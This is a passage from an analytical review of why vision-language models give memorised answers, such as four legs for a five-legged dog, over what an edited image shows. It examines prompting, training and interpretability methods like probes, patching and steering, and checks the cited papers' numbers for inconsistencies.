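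For o3, o4-mini and Grok-4, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then fell as the reasoning got longer still. The bias rate fell throughout. o3 wrote no reasoning for 36% of the questions.

These results don't show that longer reasoning caused the improvement, because the models chose how long to reason. They may have reasoned longest about the questions they were already better at. When o4-mini had access to tools, for instance, it spent an average of 17 seconds on questions about chess pieces and 10 seconds on questions about animals. Even without tools, it scored 44% on the chess pieces and almost zero on the animals.

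Comparing models with and without reasoning on the same questions is more informative. Wang and colleagues did this for two model families, allowing up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. The Qwen3-VL models did about as well with reasoning as without it. Reasoning helped the small Gemma-4 model but did not consistently help the larger one.

Tools didn't help much either. Vo and colleagues tested o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could write Python code to crop or enlarge a picture. Average accuracy on the largest version of each picture rose from 23.2% to 25.1%. The model used its tools on only 29.66% of the questions, but it was right on 51.6% of those.

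The researchers attribute the low rate of tool use to overconfidence. But o4-mini decided when to use the tools, so it may have used them on questions it was more likely to get right anyway. The results also vary greatly by subject. o4-mini used tools on 11% of the logo questions and got 69% of those right. It used them on 40% of the animal questions but still gave the usual number of legs in 79% of those answers. For animals, the published percentages correspond to six correct answers out of 72 with tools and none out of 110 without them, so using tools more often would probably not have helped much with counting legs.

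### Showing the model where to look

o4-mini often didn't look more closely, and when it did, it may have looked in the wrong place. PriVE-Tools avoids both problems by giving every model a ready-made view of the relevant part. Sun, Tu and colleagues built it on top of PriVE-Bench.

The brain scans in that benchmark are unusual because the expected answer comes mostly from the picture itself, which makes them more like the patterned grids than the five-legged dogs. The same tissue looks brighter or darker depending on the type of MRI scan. The researchers replaced the tumour in one type of scan with the same tumour from another type, so that its brightness no longer matched the surrounding brain. A model that judges by the scan as a whole misses the mismatch.

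Each model sees the original image, the counterfactual image, or both together with neutral labels. For the tool conditions, the researchers add one of four aids to the counterfactual image:

- a box around the relevant part
- an outline around it
- a crop that shows only that part
- a panel that shows it enlarged

The question and the scoring stay the same. The aids contain no text or arrows that could give away the answer. The researchers left out pictures that highlight the difference between the original and edited images, since those could reveal the edit.

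A separate language model, which doesn't see the image, sorts the yes/no and open-ended answers into correct, biased and other. Tracking the "other" category matters because an aid could lower the bias rate just by making a model less certain.

Crops and enlarged panels helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but did not help several of the six open-weight models. Showing the original and edited images together sometimes helped, but the models still often gave the usual answer, as with the side-by-side animals in VLMBias.

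The gains for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 don't show that they had already seen the altered part in the full image, because a crop or enlargement can give a model more detail. A box or outline would be better evidence because it marks the place without adding detail, though it still hints that something there is worth checking.

When an open-weight model gives the usual answer about a part that fills the picture, small size is no longer a good explanation for the error. But the model may be repeating the usual fact from the prompt. That fact also makes the originals easier, because it is the right answer for them. GPT-5 still got more than a fifth of the originals wrong, so some of the questions must be difficult for other reasons.

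### Adding worked examples to the prompt

Worked examples are pictures, each with a question and its correct answer, placed in the prompt before the actual question. They don't change the model's weights or make the test picture any clearer, so Wang and colleagues argue that if examples correct an error, the model already had the necessary visual ability.

The tests covered five tasks, including leg counts, animal colours and traffic-sign shapes. They used 1,160 pictures, 650 ordinary and 510 edited, all made with the same image generator.

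The researchers gave the models up to 32 examples. They mixed ordinary and edited pictures where possible and used each possible answer about equally often, so that a model could not improve by copying the most common answer. For each task and number of examples, they drew ten different sets and averaged the results.

With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model (235B parameters) gained 27.2 points on the counterfactual images and only 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32B model gained 15.1 points on the counterfactual images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the models how to format their answers, the models should have improved on both kinds of image. The 32B model had room to improve on the ordinary images, since it had been wrong about 13% of them.

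Counting changed the most. The 32B model gained 32.6 points on animals with an altered number of legs and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. The 235B model gained 29.4 points and lost 6.3.

These counting results are not fully consistent. Wang and colleagues list 90 ordinary and 110 edited animals. With that split, the 32B model's gain and loss would raise its overall accuracy by 14.8 points, but the paper reports 20.7. The figures would match if about 70% of the animals were edited. That would also explain the seven identical scores of 30.0% without examples, because a model that always gives the usual number is right only about the ordinary animals. But Qwen3-VL 32B would then have started at nearly 100% on ordinary animals, not the 68% the paper reports elsewhere. The gain on edited animals is large either way, but the effect on ordinary ones is uncertain.

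The claim that examples help all five model families is also weaker than it looks. The paper's summary table lists an overall gain of 18.3 points for InternVL3.5 38B, but the model's largest gain on any single task was 6.2, and an average can't be higher than the largest number in it. The table below compares the reported gains with those calculated from the separate task results, which include both ordinary and edited pictures.

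| Model | Leg counting, no examples | Leg counting, 16 examples | Gain over all tasks, as reported | Gain over all tasks, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 42.0% | 76.4% | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 33.0% | 53.7% | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.0% | 46.6% | 30.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 30.0% | 31.0% | 15.5 | 2.3 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 30.0% | 30.6% | 18.3 | 3.2 |

Examples clearly helped three of these models but did little for the other two, whose leg counting barely improved. Examples were also unreliable for small models. Among versions with about 3 to 4 billion parameters, only Qwen3-VL gained more than a point on leg counting.

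### Why did examples seem not to help in VLMBias?

Vo and colleagues had also tried worked examples, with mixed results, though they wrote that the examples don't help. With one four-legged and one five-legged animal as examples, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the altered animals rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, while o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%. o4-mini gave the usual answer less often, with its bias rate falling by almost 17 points, but it mostly switched to other wrong numbers.

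Wang and colleagues think that two examples with only two different answers were too few. This is plausible, because the larger Qwen3-VL models kept improving up to 32 examples. In addition, a quarter of the VLMBias animals were three-legged birds, and neither example showed three legs. The choice of examples also matters. Qwen3-VL 32B averaged 53.7% on leg counting with 16 examples, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the ten sets of examples.

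The model seems to matter at least as much as the number and variety of examples. InternVL3.5 38B gained less than a point on the legs from 16 balanced examples, whereas GPT-4.1 gained almost 16 points from two. It may also matter that o4-mini sometimes treated the labels on the examples as possibly wrong. Reasoning doesn't always make examples less effective, since the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL did about as well with them as the other versions. Testing o4-mini with 16 balanced examples would show whether having too few was the main problem.

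The two studies also measured success differently. In VLMBias, a model could raise its score just by answering 5 more often. Wang and colleagues included ordinary animals and used every number of legs from one to five, so answering 5 more often would have made their models wrong on many images.

### Do examples make a model look, or only tell it that odd animals are common?

If half the examples show edited animals, a model can infer that unusual leg counts are common in this test. Moderately strong visual evidence can then be enough to change its answer, as in the Bayesian example about five-legged dogs. Such a model would become much more accurate on edited animals and slightly less accurate on ordinary ones, which is roughly what happened. The examples might also clarify that the question is about the visible legs, or cause the model to count them when it otherwise wouldn't.

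All of these explanations require the model to get some information about the legs from the picture. If it couldn't distinguish four legs from five, learning that odd animals are common would lead it to give more unusual answers for ordinary animals too, so gains on edited animals would come with large losses on ordinary ones. The results are therefore good evidence that Qwen3-VL had visual information it wasn't using, though they don't show why.

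Other kinds of examples help narrow down the explanation. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL 32B on leg counting with 16 examples of different types. They always took the model's most probable answer, so the first two numbers below differ slightly from those in the table of models.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on leg counting |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals with ordinary and unusual leg counts | 54.4% |
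| Plain shapes to count | 43.5% |
| Animals to name the colour of | 34.6% |
| Leg-counting examples with blank images | 28.4% |
| Traffic signs to name the shape of | 25.2% |
| Plain shapes to name the colour of | 20.2% |

Examples of counting plain shapes produced about half of the full gain. They contain no odd animals, so this half can't come from learning that odd animals are common. The model must have learned something about the task, probably that it should count what is visible. The other half could come from seeing odd animals, or just from examples that resemble the test more closely.

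Replacing the pictures with blank images leaves the answers the same, so the model can still tell that answers such as 1, 3 and 5 are common. Accuracy still fell slightly, which counts against the idea that the model only needed to know how common unusual answers are. But the model might also have taken the blank images to mean that the answers have nothing to do with the pictures. And because the scores combine ordinary and edited animals, the blank images could have helped with the edited ones and hurt with the ordinary ones.

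A more direct test would give a model 16 example images of animals with the usual number of legs. These would demonstrate counting without suggesting that unusual numbers are likely. If accuracy on edited animals still rose, the examples would have made the model rely more on the image. Researchers could then increase the share of edited animals among the examples to measure how much that adds to accuracy.

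The argument also assumes that a few examples don't teach a model to count, and a test by Wang and colleagues seems to support this. They used 450 pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, with no animal to suggest an answer. Examples didn't improve accuracy consistently, and for some numbers, including 10 and 15, they lowered it.

Examples can improve counting in easier pictures. With 16 examples, Gemma-4 31B's accuracy on pictures of one to eight circles rose from 54.4% to 83.8%. These pictures had no usual number of circles to override, so Gemma may instead have learned to ignore the other shapes, or to put its answer in the curly brackets that the scoring software required. Part of its improvement at counting legs could have the same cause, and its low score without examples probably understated how well it could count.

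The evidence is clearer for Qwen3-VL 32B, which could already count the circles. Examples raised its score on them only from 93.8% to 95.5%, while its accuracy on legs rose by more than 20 points. When the question began with a reminder of the usual number of legs, examples improved accuracy by almost the same amount, from 28.9% to 51.0%. Even with examples, Qwen was right about only 36% of the edited animals, compared with 70% for Gemma-4 31B. Worked examples therefore correct only some of Qwen's errors, and the rest may come from difficulty in seeing or counting the legs.

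### Training on pairs of edited images

Examples in a prompt have to be supplied again each time, and 32 pictures take up a lot of space, whereas training could have a lasting effect. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained small models on pairs of images in which the same question has different answers, in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*. Researchers paired photographs in a similar way for visual question answering a decade earlier, but software can now create the second image.

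A VLM looks at a picture and a question about it, then describes an edit that would change the answer. An image editor makes the change. A VLM then accepts the original and edited pictures as a pair only if the answer has changed and the rest of the scene still matches. The researchers made 2,365 pairs for training and 594 for testing.

They used distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next word. Here the teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student that also received a hint about the answer. The student had to match the teacher on both images, *A* and *B*. It also had to match how the teacher's probabilities changed between them:

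$$\Delta = \log p(\text{word} \mid I_A, Q) - \log p(\text{word} \mid I_B, Q).$$

The subtraction cancels any preference that is the same for both images. If a student favours "four" equally strongly whether the dog has four legs or five, that preference can't help it match the teacher's change. To match it, the student's answer has to depend on the part of the image that changed.

The table shows paired accuracy and the average score on seven standard benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3.5.

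| Training | Paired accuracy, 0.8B | Standard benchmarks, 0.8B | Paired accuracy, 4B | Standard benchmarks, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 60.2% | 47.6% | 77.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.9% | 61.9% | 48.6% | 77.4% |
| Self-distillation without the paired method | 41.9% | 67.8% | 60.6% | 79.8% |
| Self-distillation with the paired method | 48.3% | 68.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% |

For the 4B model, paired accuracy rose by 18 points, of which self-distillation alone added 13 and the paired method added 5. For the smaller model, the paired method accounted for more than half of the gain.

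The training did no obvious harm to performance on ordinary images. Both models scored higher than before on all seven standard benchmarks, including HallusionBench, which contains edited charts and maps. But the benchmarks may not reveal every drawback. A model that relies less on expectations could do worse when the picture is unclear, for example when a wall hides two of a dog's legs. To check this, the researchers would need to test the trained models on pictures where the usual answer is right but hard to see.

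It is also unclear how much this training would help with five-legged dogs. An edit only has to change the answer, so it can be one that doesn't contradict common knowledge, such as turning a red car blue. The models may have become better at noticing details without becoming better at overriding what they expect. The test pairs also came from the same process as the training pairs, which probably made them easier for the trained models.

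Unlike worked examples, this training can't show that the original models already had the necessary visual ability. Sun, Ji and colleagues updated the whole network, including the vision encoder, so the models may have learned to detect details they had missed before. Repeating the training with the vision encoder frozen would help to test this. If the gains were just as large, the original encoder was probably already passing on the necessary details.

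## Does the network register the change that its answer ignores?

When a model answers that a five-legged dog has four legs, its vision encoder may have missed the fifth leg, or the encoder may have passed the information on without it affecting the answer. Researchers can't tell which happened from answers alone, but with open-weight models they can read and change the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer.

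The language model in a VLM is a stack of a few dozen layers. Each layer updates a separate list of activations for every image token and every word. Attention heads within each layer copy information from one position in the sequence to another. The model produces its answer at the last position, so any information it uses from the image has to reach that position.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for instance to separate pictures of four-legged and five-legged animals. If the probe can also separate new pictures, the activations contain something that distinguishes the two groups. That doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the distinguishing feature is the number of legs.

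Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. If copying them from a run on a picture of a yellow banana into a run on a picture of a blue one changes the answer to "yellow", the copied activations carry information that affects the answer. The more activations are copied, the closer this comes to swapping the pictures.

A steering vector is the average difference between a model's activations for two kinds of input. Researchers add it to the activations in a new run to push the answer in one direction. If the answer changes, the vector can control the model's behaviour, but the model may not normally use that difference to decide.

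### Can a probe read the number of legs?

Vo and colleagues trained probes on LLaVA-OneVision-S, which joins the SigLIP vision encoder (400 million parameters) to a very small language model (500 million). They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, using 5,598 for training, 300 for validation and 696 for testing. They also used versions of these pictures cropped to the legs, and an equal number of pictures of four or five plain rectangles. At each of three points in the network, they averaged the activations over all positions before training the probe.

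| | Animals, full picture | Animals, cropped | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 95.26% | 95.98% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the connector | 91.24% | 93.39% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.08% | 95.40% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answers | 49.71% | 41.95% | 65.52% |

The researchers conclude that vision encoders detect the extra leg but language models override this evidence with memorised knowledge. However, they tested only one encoder, paired with a language model far smaller than those in commercial systems.

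The probes also don't show the language model erasing the leg count. Between the connector and the last layer, probe accuracy fell by about 2 points, or 15 pictures, on the full pictures but rose by 2 points on the cropped ones. The leg count was still present at the last layer, although because of the averaging, we can't tell whether it had reached the last position.

The rectangles are a bigger problem for the researchers' conclusion. There is no usual number of rectangles to remember, yet the model's answers were 34 points less accurate than the probe on its last layer, compared with a gap of 39 points for the full animal pictures. A model can evidently fail to use information that a probe can detect, even when no remembered answer conflicts with it. The probe's task is easier, since it learns a single distinction from thousands of labelled examples, while the model has to find the objects,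 count them and put the result into words.

The probe may also have detected something other than legs. The pictures came from the same procedure as the VLMBias animals, so if the four-legged ones weren't edited, a probe could tell the groups apart by faint traces of editing. Cropping wouldn't prevent this, because the edited region stays in the picture. The rectangles have no such traces, but five rectangles usually cover more of the picture than four, so a probe might distinguish them by covered area rather than number.

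One way to check would be to run the probe on pictures of four-legged animals whose tails had been edited with the same tool. If the probe classified many of them as five-legged, it would have learned to detect editing. Without this check, the 95.26% result shows only that the encoder's output differs between the two groups of pictures, and the number of legs is a plausible but unconfirmed reason.

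### Steering between the image and memory

For colour, there is better evidence that a model can have both answers available at once. Golovanevsky and colleagues applied early decoding, also called the logit lens, to the models they had tested with Visual CounterFact. This method converts the activations after an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as if the network ended there. The results are approximate because the conversion is designed for the last layer.

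When LLaVA-Next was shown a recoloured object and asked what colour most such objects are, the usual colour often became more probable in the middle and later layers before the visible colour overtook it near the end. When the model was asked about the object in the picture, the visible colour was clearly ahead by the middle layers.

The researchers describe a general pattern in which models favour the remembered answer in early layers and the visible one in later layers. But with the "most" question, the favoured colour switched between layers in 58% of the colour examples for LLaVA-Next, 25% for Qwen2-VL and only 11% for Janus-Pro. Janus-Pro's switches were more often from the visible colour to the usual one than the reverse. The evidence for competition between layers therefore comes mainly from LLaVA-Next.

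To control which answer wins, they built a steering vector for each layer *l*:

$$S^{l} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h^{l}_{i,\text{this}} - h^{l}_{i,\text{most}}\right).$$

Here *h* stands for the activations at the last position, *i* for one of the *D* counterfactual pictures, and "this" and "most" for the two questions about it. Adding the vector should push the model towards the visible answer, and subtracting it towards the remembered one. The paper reports the share of answers that switched when the vector was applied to inputs the model had originally got wrong.

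| Model | Colour, memory to image | Colour, image to memory | Size, memory to image | Size, image to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |

For colour, steering towards the image worked best over four neighbouring layers slightly past the middle of the network, such as layers 16 to 19 in LLaVA-Next. Steering towards memory took up to eight layers and worked less often.

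The same vector is used for strawberries, bananas and elephants, so it can't contain the answer "red" or "blue", and the model has to supply the colour itself. Steering restored the usual colour in about half of the wrong answers to the "most" question, so in those cases the model must have had that knowledge available, even though it had just reported the colour in the picture.

The switches towards the image are more impressive but harder to interpret. Most of the models' errors about the object in the picture were disagreements about shades, so there can't have been many answers from memory to correct. The results are also close to a best case, because the researchers built and tested the vectors on the same dataset and report the layers where steering worked best.

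Changing "most" to "this" in the question raised LLaVA-Next's attention to the image tokens by 13%, whereas steering brought it up to 40%. Because the steering vector can push a network further than an ordinary prompt would, it is less certain that the model normally resolves the conflict in the same way.

### Which attention heads favour memory or the image?

A steering vector changes the whole representation at the last position, whereas Ortu and colleagues used their sentence-completion test to look for the individual attention heads involved. They applied the logit lens to the output of each head in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B to see whether it made the usual word ("moon" for the howling wolf) or the visible one ("sun") more likely. For each model, they selected the 20 heads that most consistently favoured the usual word and the 20 that most consistently favoured the visible one. Most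 of these heads were in the last layers.

In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads favouring the visible word directed about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with under 30% for those favouring the usual word and 22% for the average head. When the researchers weakened the first group's attention to the image and strengthened the second group's attention to the text during a run, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the usual word in 74% of cases instead of 27%. For Gemma3, the share rose from 18% to 83%. Applying the same change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

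The opposite change is more relevant to counterfactual tests because it could correct errors. With it, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the usual word to the one matching the image in 16% of cases, down from 27%, a net drop of about two fifths. In the cases that switched, the network must have had some information about the visible object. The remaining cases may have needed a stronger intervention or clearer visual information.

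The selected heads can also help locate the source of that information in the image. The researchers erased the image patches that received the most attention from the image-favouring heads. Erasing 10% to 30% of the patches greatly increased the preference for the usual word, which eventually levelled off at around 80%. Erasing the same number of random patches had little effect. In 20 pictures where the researchers outlined the odd object, Gemma3's image-favouring heads typically gave it over four times as much attention as the background.

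These heads don't seem necessary for vision in general. Suppressing their attention to the image left both models' accuracy unchanged on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains. But POPE is fairly easy, and other heads may have taken over.

### Tracing colour conflicts with patching

Lietzow and colleagues went further and removed heads altogether. They showed five models the recoloured objects and asked what colour the object is either "here" or "usually". For the same picture, they copied activations at the last position from the run with one question into the run with the other.

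To measure the effect, they used the scores that the network assigns to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. Let Δ be the score of the usual colour minus the score of the visible colour. The restoration score is

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}},$$

where the source is the run they copied from and the target is the run they copied into. Suppose Δ is 4 for the "usually" question and −6 for the "here" question. If copying one head's output from the second run into the first lowers Δ from 4 to −1, then *R* is (−1 − 4)/(−6 − 4) = 0.5, so that head accounts for half of the difference between the two runs.

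Most heads had scores near zero. Only 2.5% to 4.8% stood out, mainly in the second half of the network, and these included some that worked against the copied answer. The researchers then zeroed the output of every head that promoted the copied answer. This switched 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the visible one, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour. They conclude that models report what the image shows by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory instead.

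Some of the late heads seem to raise the score of a colour word directly, while many earlier ones seem to affect the answer indirectly, probably by controlling what information reaches the later layers. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the selected heads shifted their attention from the image to the text when the question was about the usual colour. In PaliGemma they kept attending to the image, so attention alone would not have been a reliable way to tell what these heads do.

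The conclusion about a default depends heavily on how the researchers selected the heads. They chose heads whose output changed with the question, so they may have picked the ones that respond to the word "usually". As a check, they selected heads again, this time keeping the question fixed and comparing the recoloured picture with the original.

| Model | Heads selected by changing the question: "usually" answers switched | Same heads: "here" answers switched | Heads selected by changing the picture: "usually" answers switched | Same heads: "here" answers switched |
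|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

The researchers point out that even 40.6% is well below 68%, so visible answers are harder to disrupt. But in three of the five models, the second set of heads mattered more for the visible answer than for the remembered one. Reporting what the image shows therefore also depends on particular heads, at least in some models, and "default" may be too strong a word.

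The main result extends beyond colour. On odd scenes from WHOOPS!, such as a snowplow clearing sand, removing the heads switched between 38% and 59% of the answers that came from memory, depending on the model, and between 4% and 14% of the answers that matched the image. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, and for LLaVA-NeXT the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Do these results explain the benchmark failures?

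Lietzow and colleagues kept only pictures for which the model gave the visible colour when asked about the picture and the usual colour when asked about memory. This left 73 to 212 of the 467 pictures, depending on the model. The selection makes the measurements cleaner, but they describe only cases in which the network handles the conflict successfully. A model that miscounts a dog's legs answers from memory when asked about the picture. In that case, the same heads might be active at the wrong time, or the model might not have a usable count to report.

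Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did include failures, though again only for colour. For each of ten models, they separated the cases in which the visible colour had the higher score from those in which the usual colour did. They then measured how much the activations for the recoloured picture differed from those for the original. For most models, the difference was about the same size in both groups. Probes could also read the visible colour from early layers almost equally well in both groups. The researchers conclude that the models had registered the visible colour in the failed cases too, and that the failure came later, when the models weighed the image against memory.

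That is reasonable evidence that the models received the colour, but weaker evidence about what went wrong afterwards. The gap between the two colours' scores at the last layer correlated strongly with success (0.847), while the strength of the earlier signal barely did (0.198). But the researchers defined success by which colour had the higher score at the last layer, so the first correlation is close to guaranteed.

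In their patching experiment, they copied the activations at all positions from the run on the original picture into the run on the recoloured one. This changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the visible colour, which was correct, to the usual one. But the original picture also shows the usual colour. The patched model may have been reporting the yellow banana in that picture, for example, so memory isn't needed to explain the change.

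When they copied only the activations at the last position, at most 1% of the answers switched from the visible colour to the usual one, whereas Lietzow and colleagues found large effects there. The results are compatible because the first experiment changed the picture, whose information is spread over the image tokens, while Lietzow and colleagues changed the question. Later layers can also read the colour from the image tokens again, which would undo a change made only at the last position.

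If the network already represents the visible colour, steering towards that colour should correct the failures. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried this in early layers, which improved the models' use of the image by at most 3.8% and reduced it in some setups. They may have steered in the wrong place or too weakly, but without a larger gain, their explanation lacks its most convincing evidence.

Wang and colleagues come closest to intervening on wrong leg counts. They used variants of the logit lens to label each image token by the words it most resembled. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, some tokens resembled "peacock" and others "leg". With 16 worked examples in the prompt, the Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 models attended less to tokens like "peacock" and more to tokens like "leg" while answering.

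A shift in attention doesn't have to cause a change in the answer, so they also blocked the "peacock" tokens while the model was answering, without giving it any examples. Accuracy on leg counting rose by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and by 17.9 points for Gemma-4 31B, from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of random tokens helped less. Qwen's gain was about two thirds of its gain from the worked examples. Both models also improved by 3 to 15 points on colour and on the shapes of traffic signs.

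These gains show that the models could get more leg counts right from the same encoded picture. The researchers attribute them to removing the cue that triggers the usual number. But the random tokens came from parts of the picture that resembled neither the animal nor its legs. Blocking the peacock's body may also isolate the legs and make them easier to count, much like removing the background. A better control would block the body of an invented creature with no usual number of legs. If that helped just as much, reduced clutter would be the better explanation.

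Weak counting probably still causes some of the errors. In Wang and colleagues' study, worked examples helped models less when the edited animals had four or five legs than when they had fewer, even though none of the animals had its usual number of legs.

None of these experiments traces a miscount through the network to the point where the model comes to favor the wrong number over the right one. Vo and colleagues report that models can attend to the correct regions and still answer wrongly, but attending to a leg doesn't mean the model has counted it. Steering could test this more directly. Researchers could build a vector from the questions "How many legs does this animal have?" and "How many legs do most animals of this kind have?", using animals with many different leg counts, and add it when the model miscounts a new animal. The vector would be the same for every picture, so it couldn't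 supply the number. If the model then answered 3 for a three-legged bird and 5 for a five-legged dog, it must have had the counts available. If it gave a mixture of other wrong numbers, it probably never had a reliable count.
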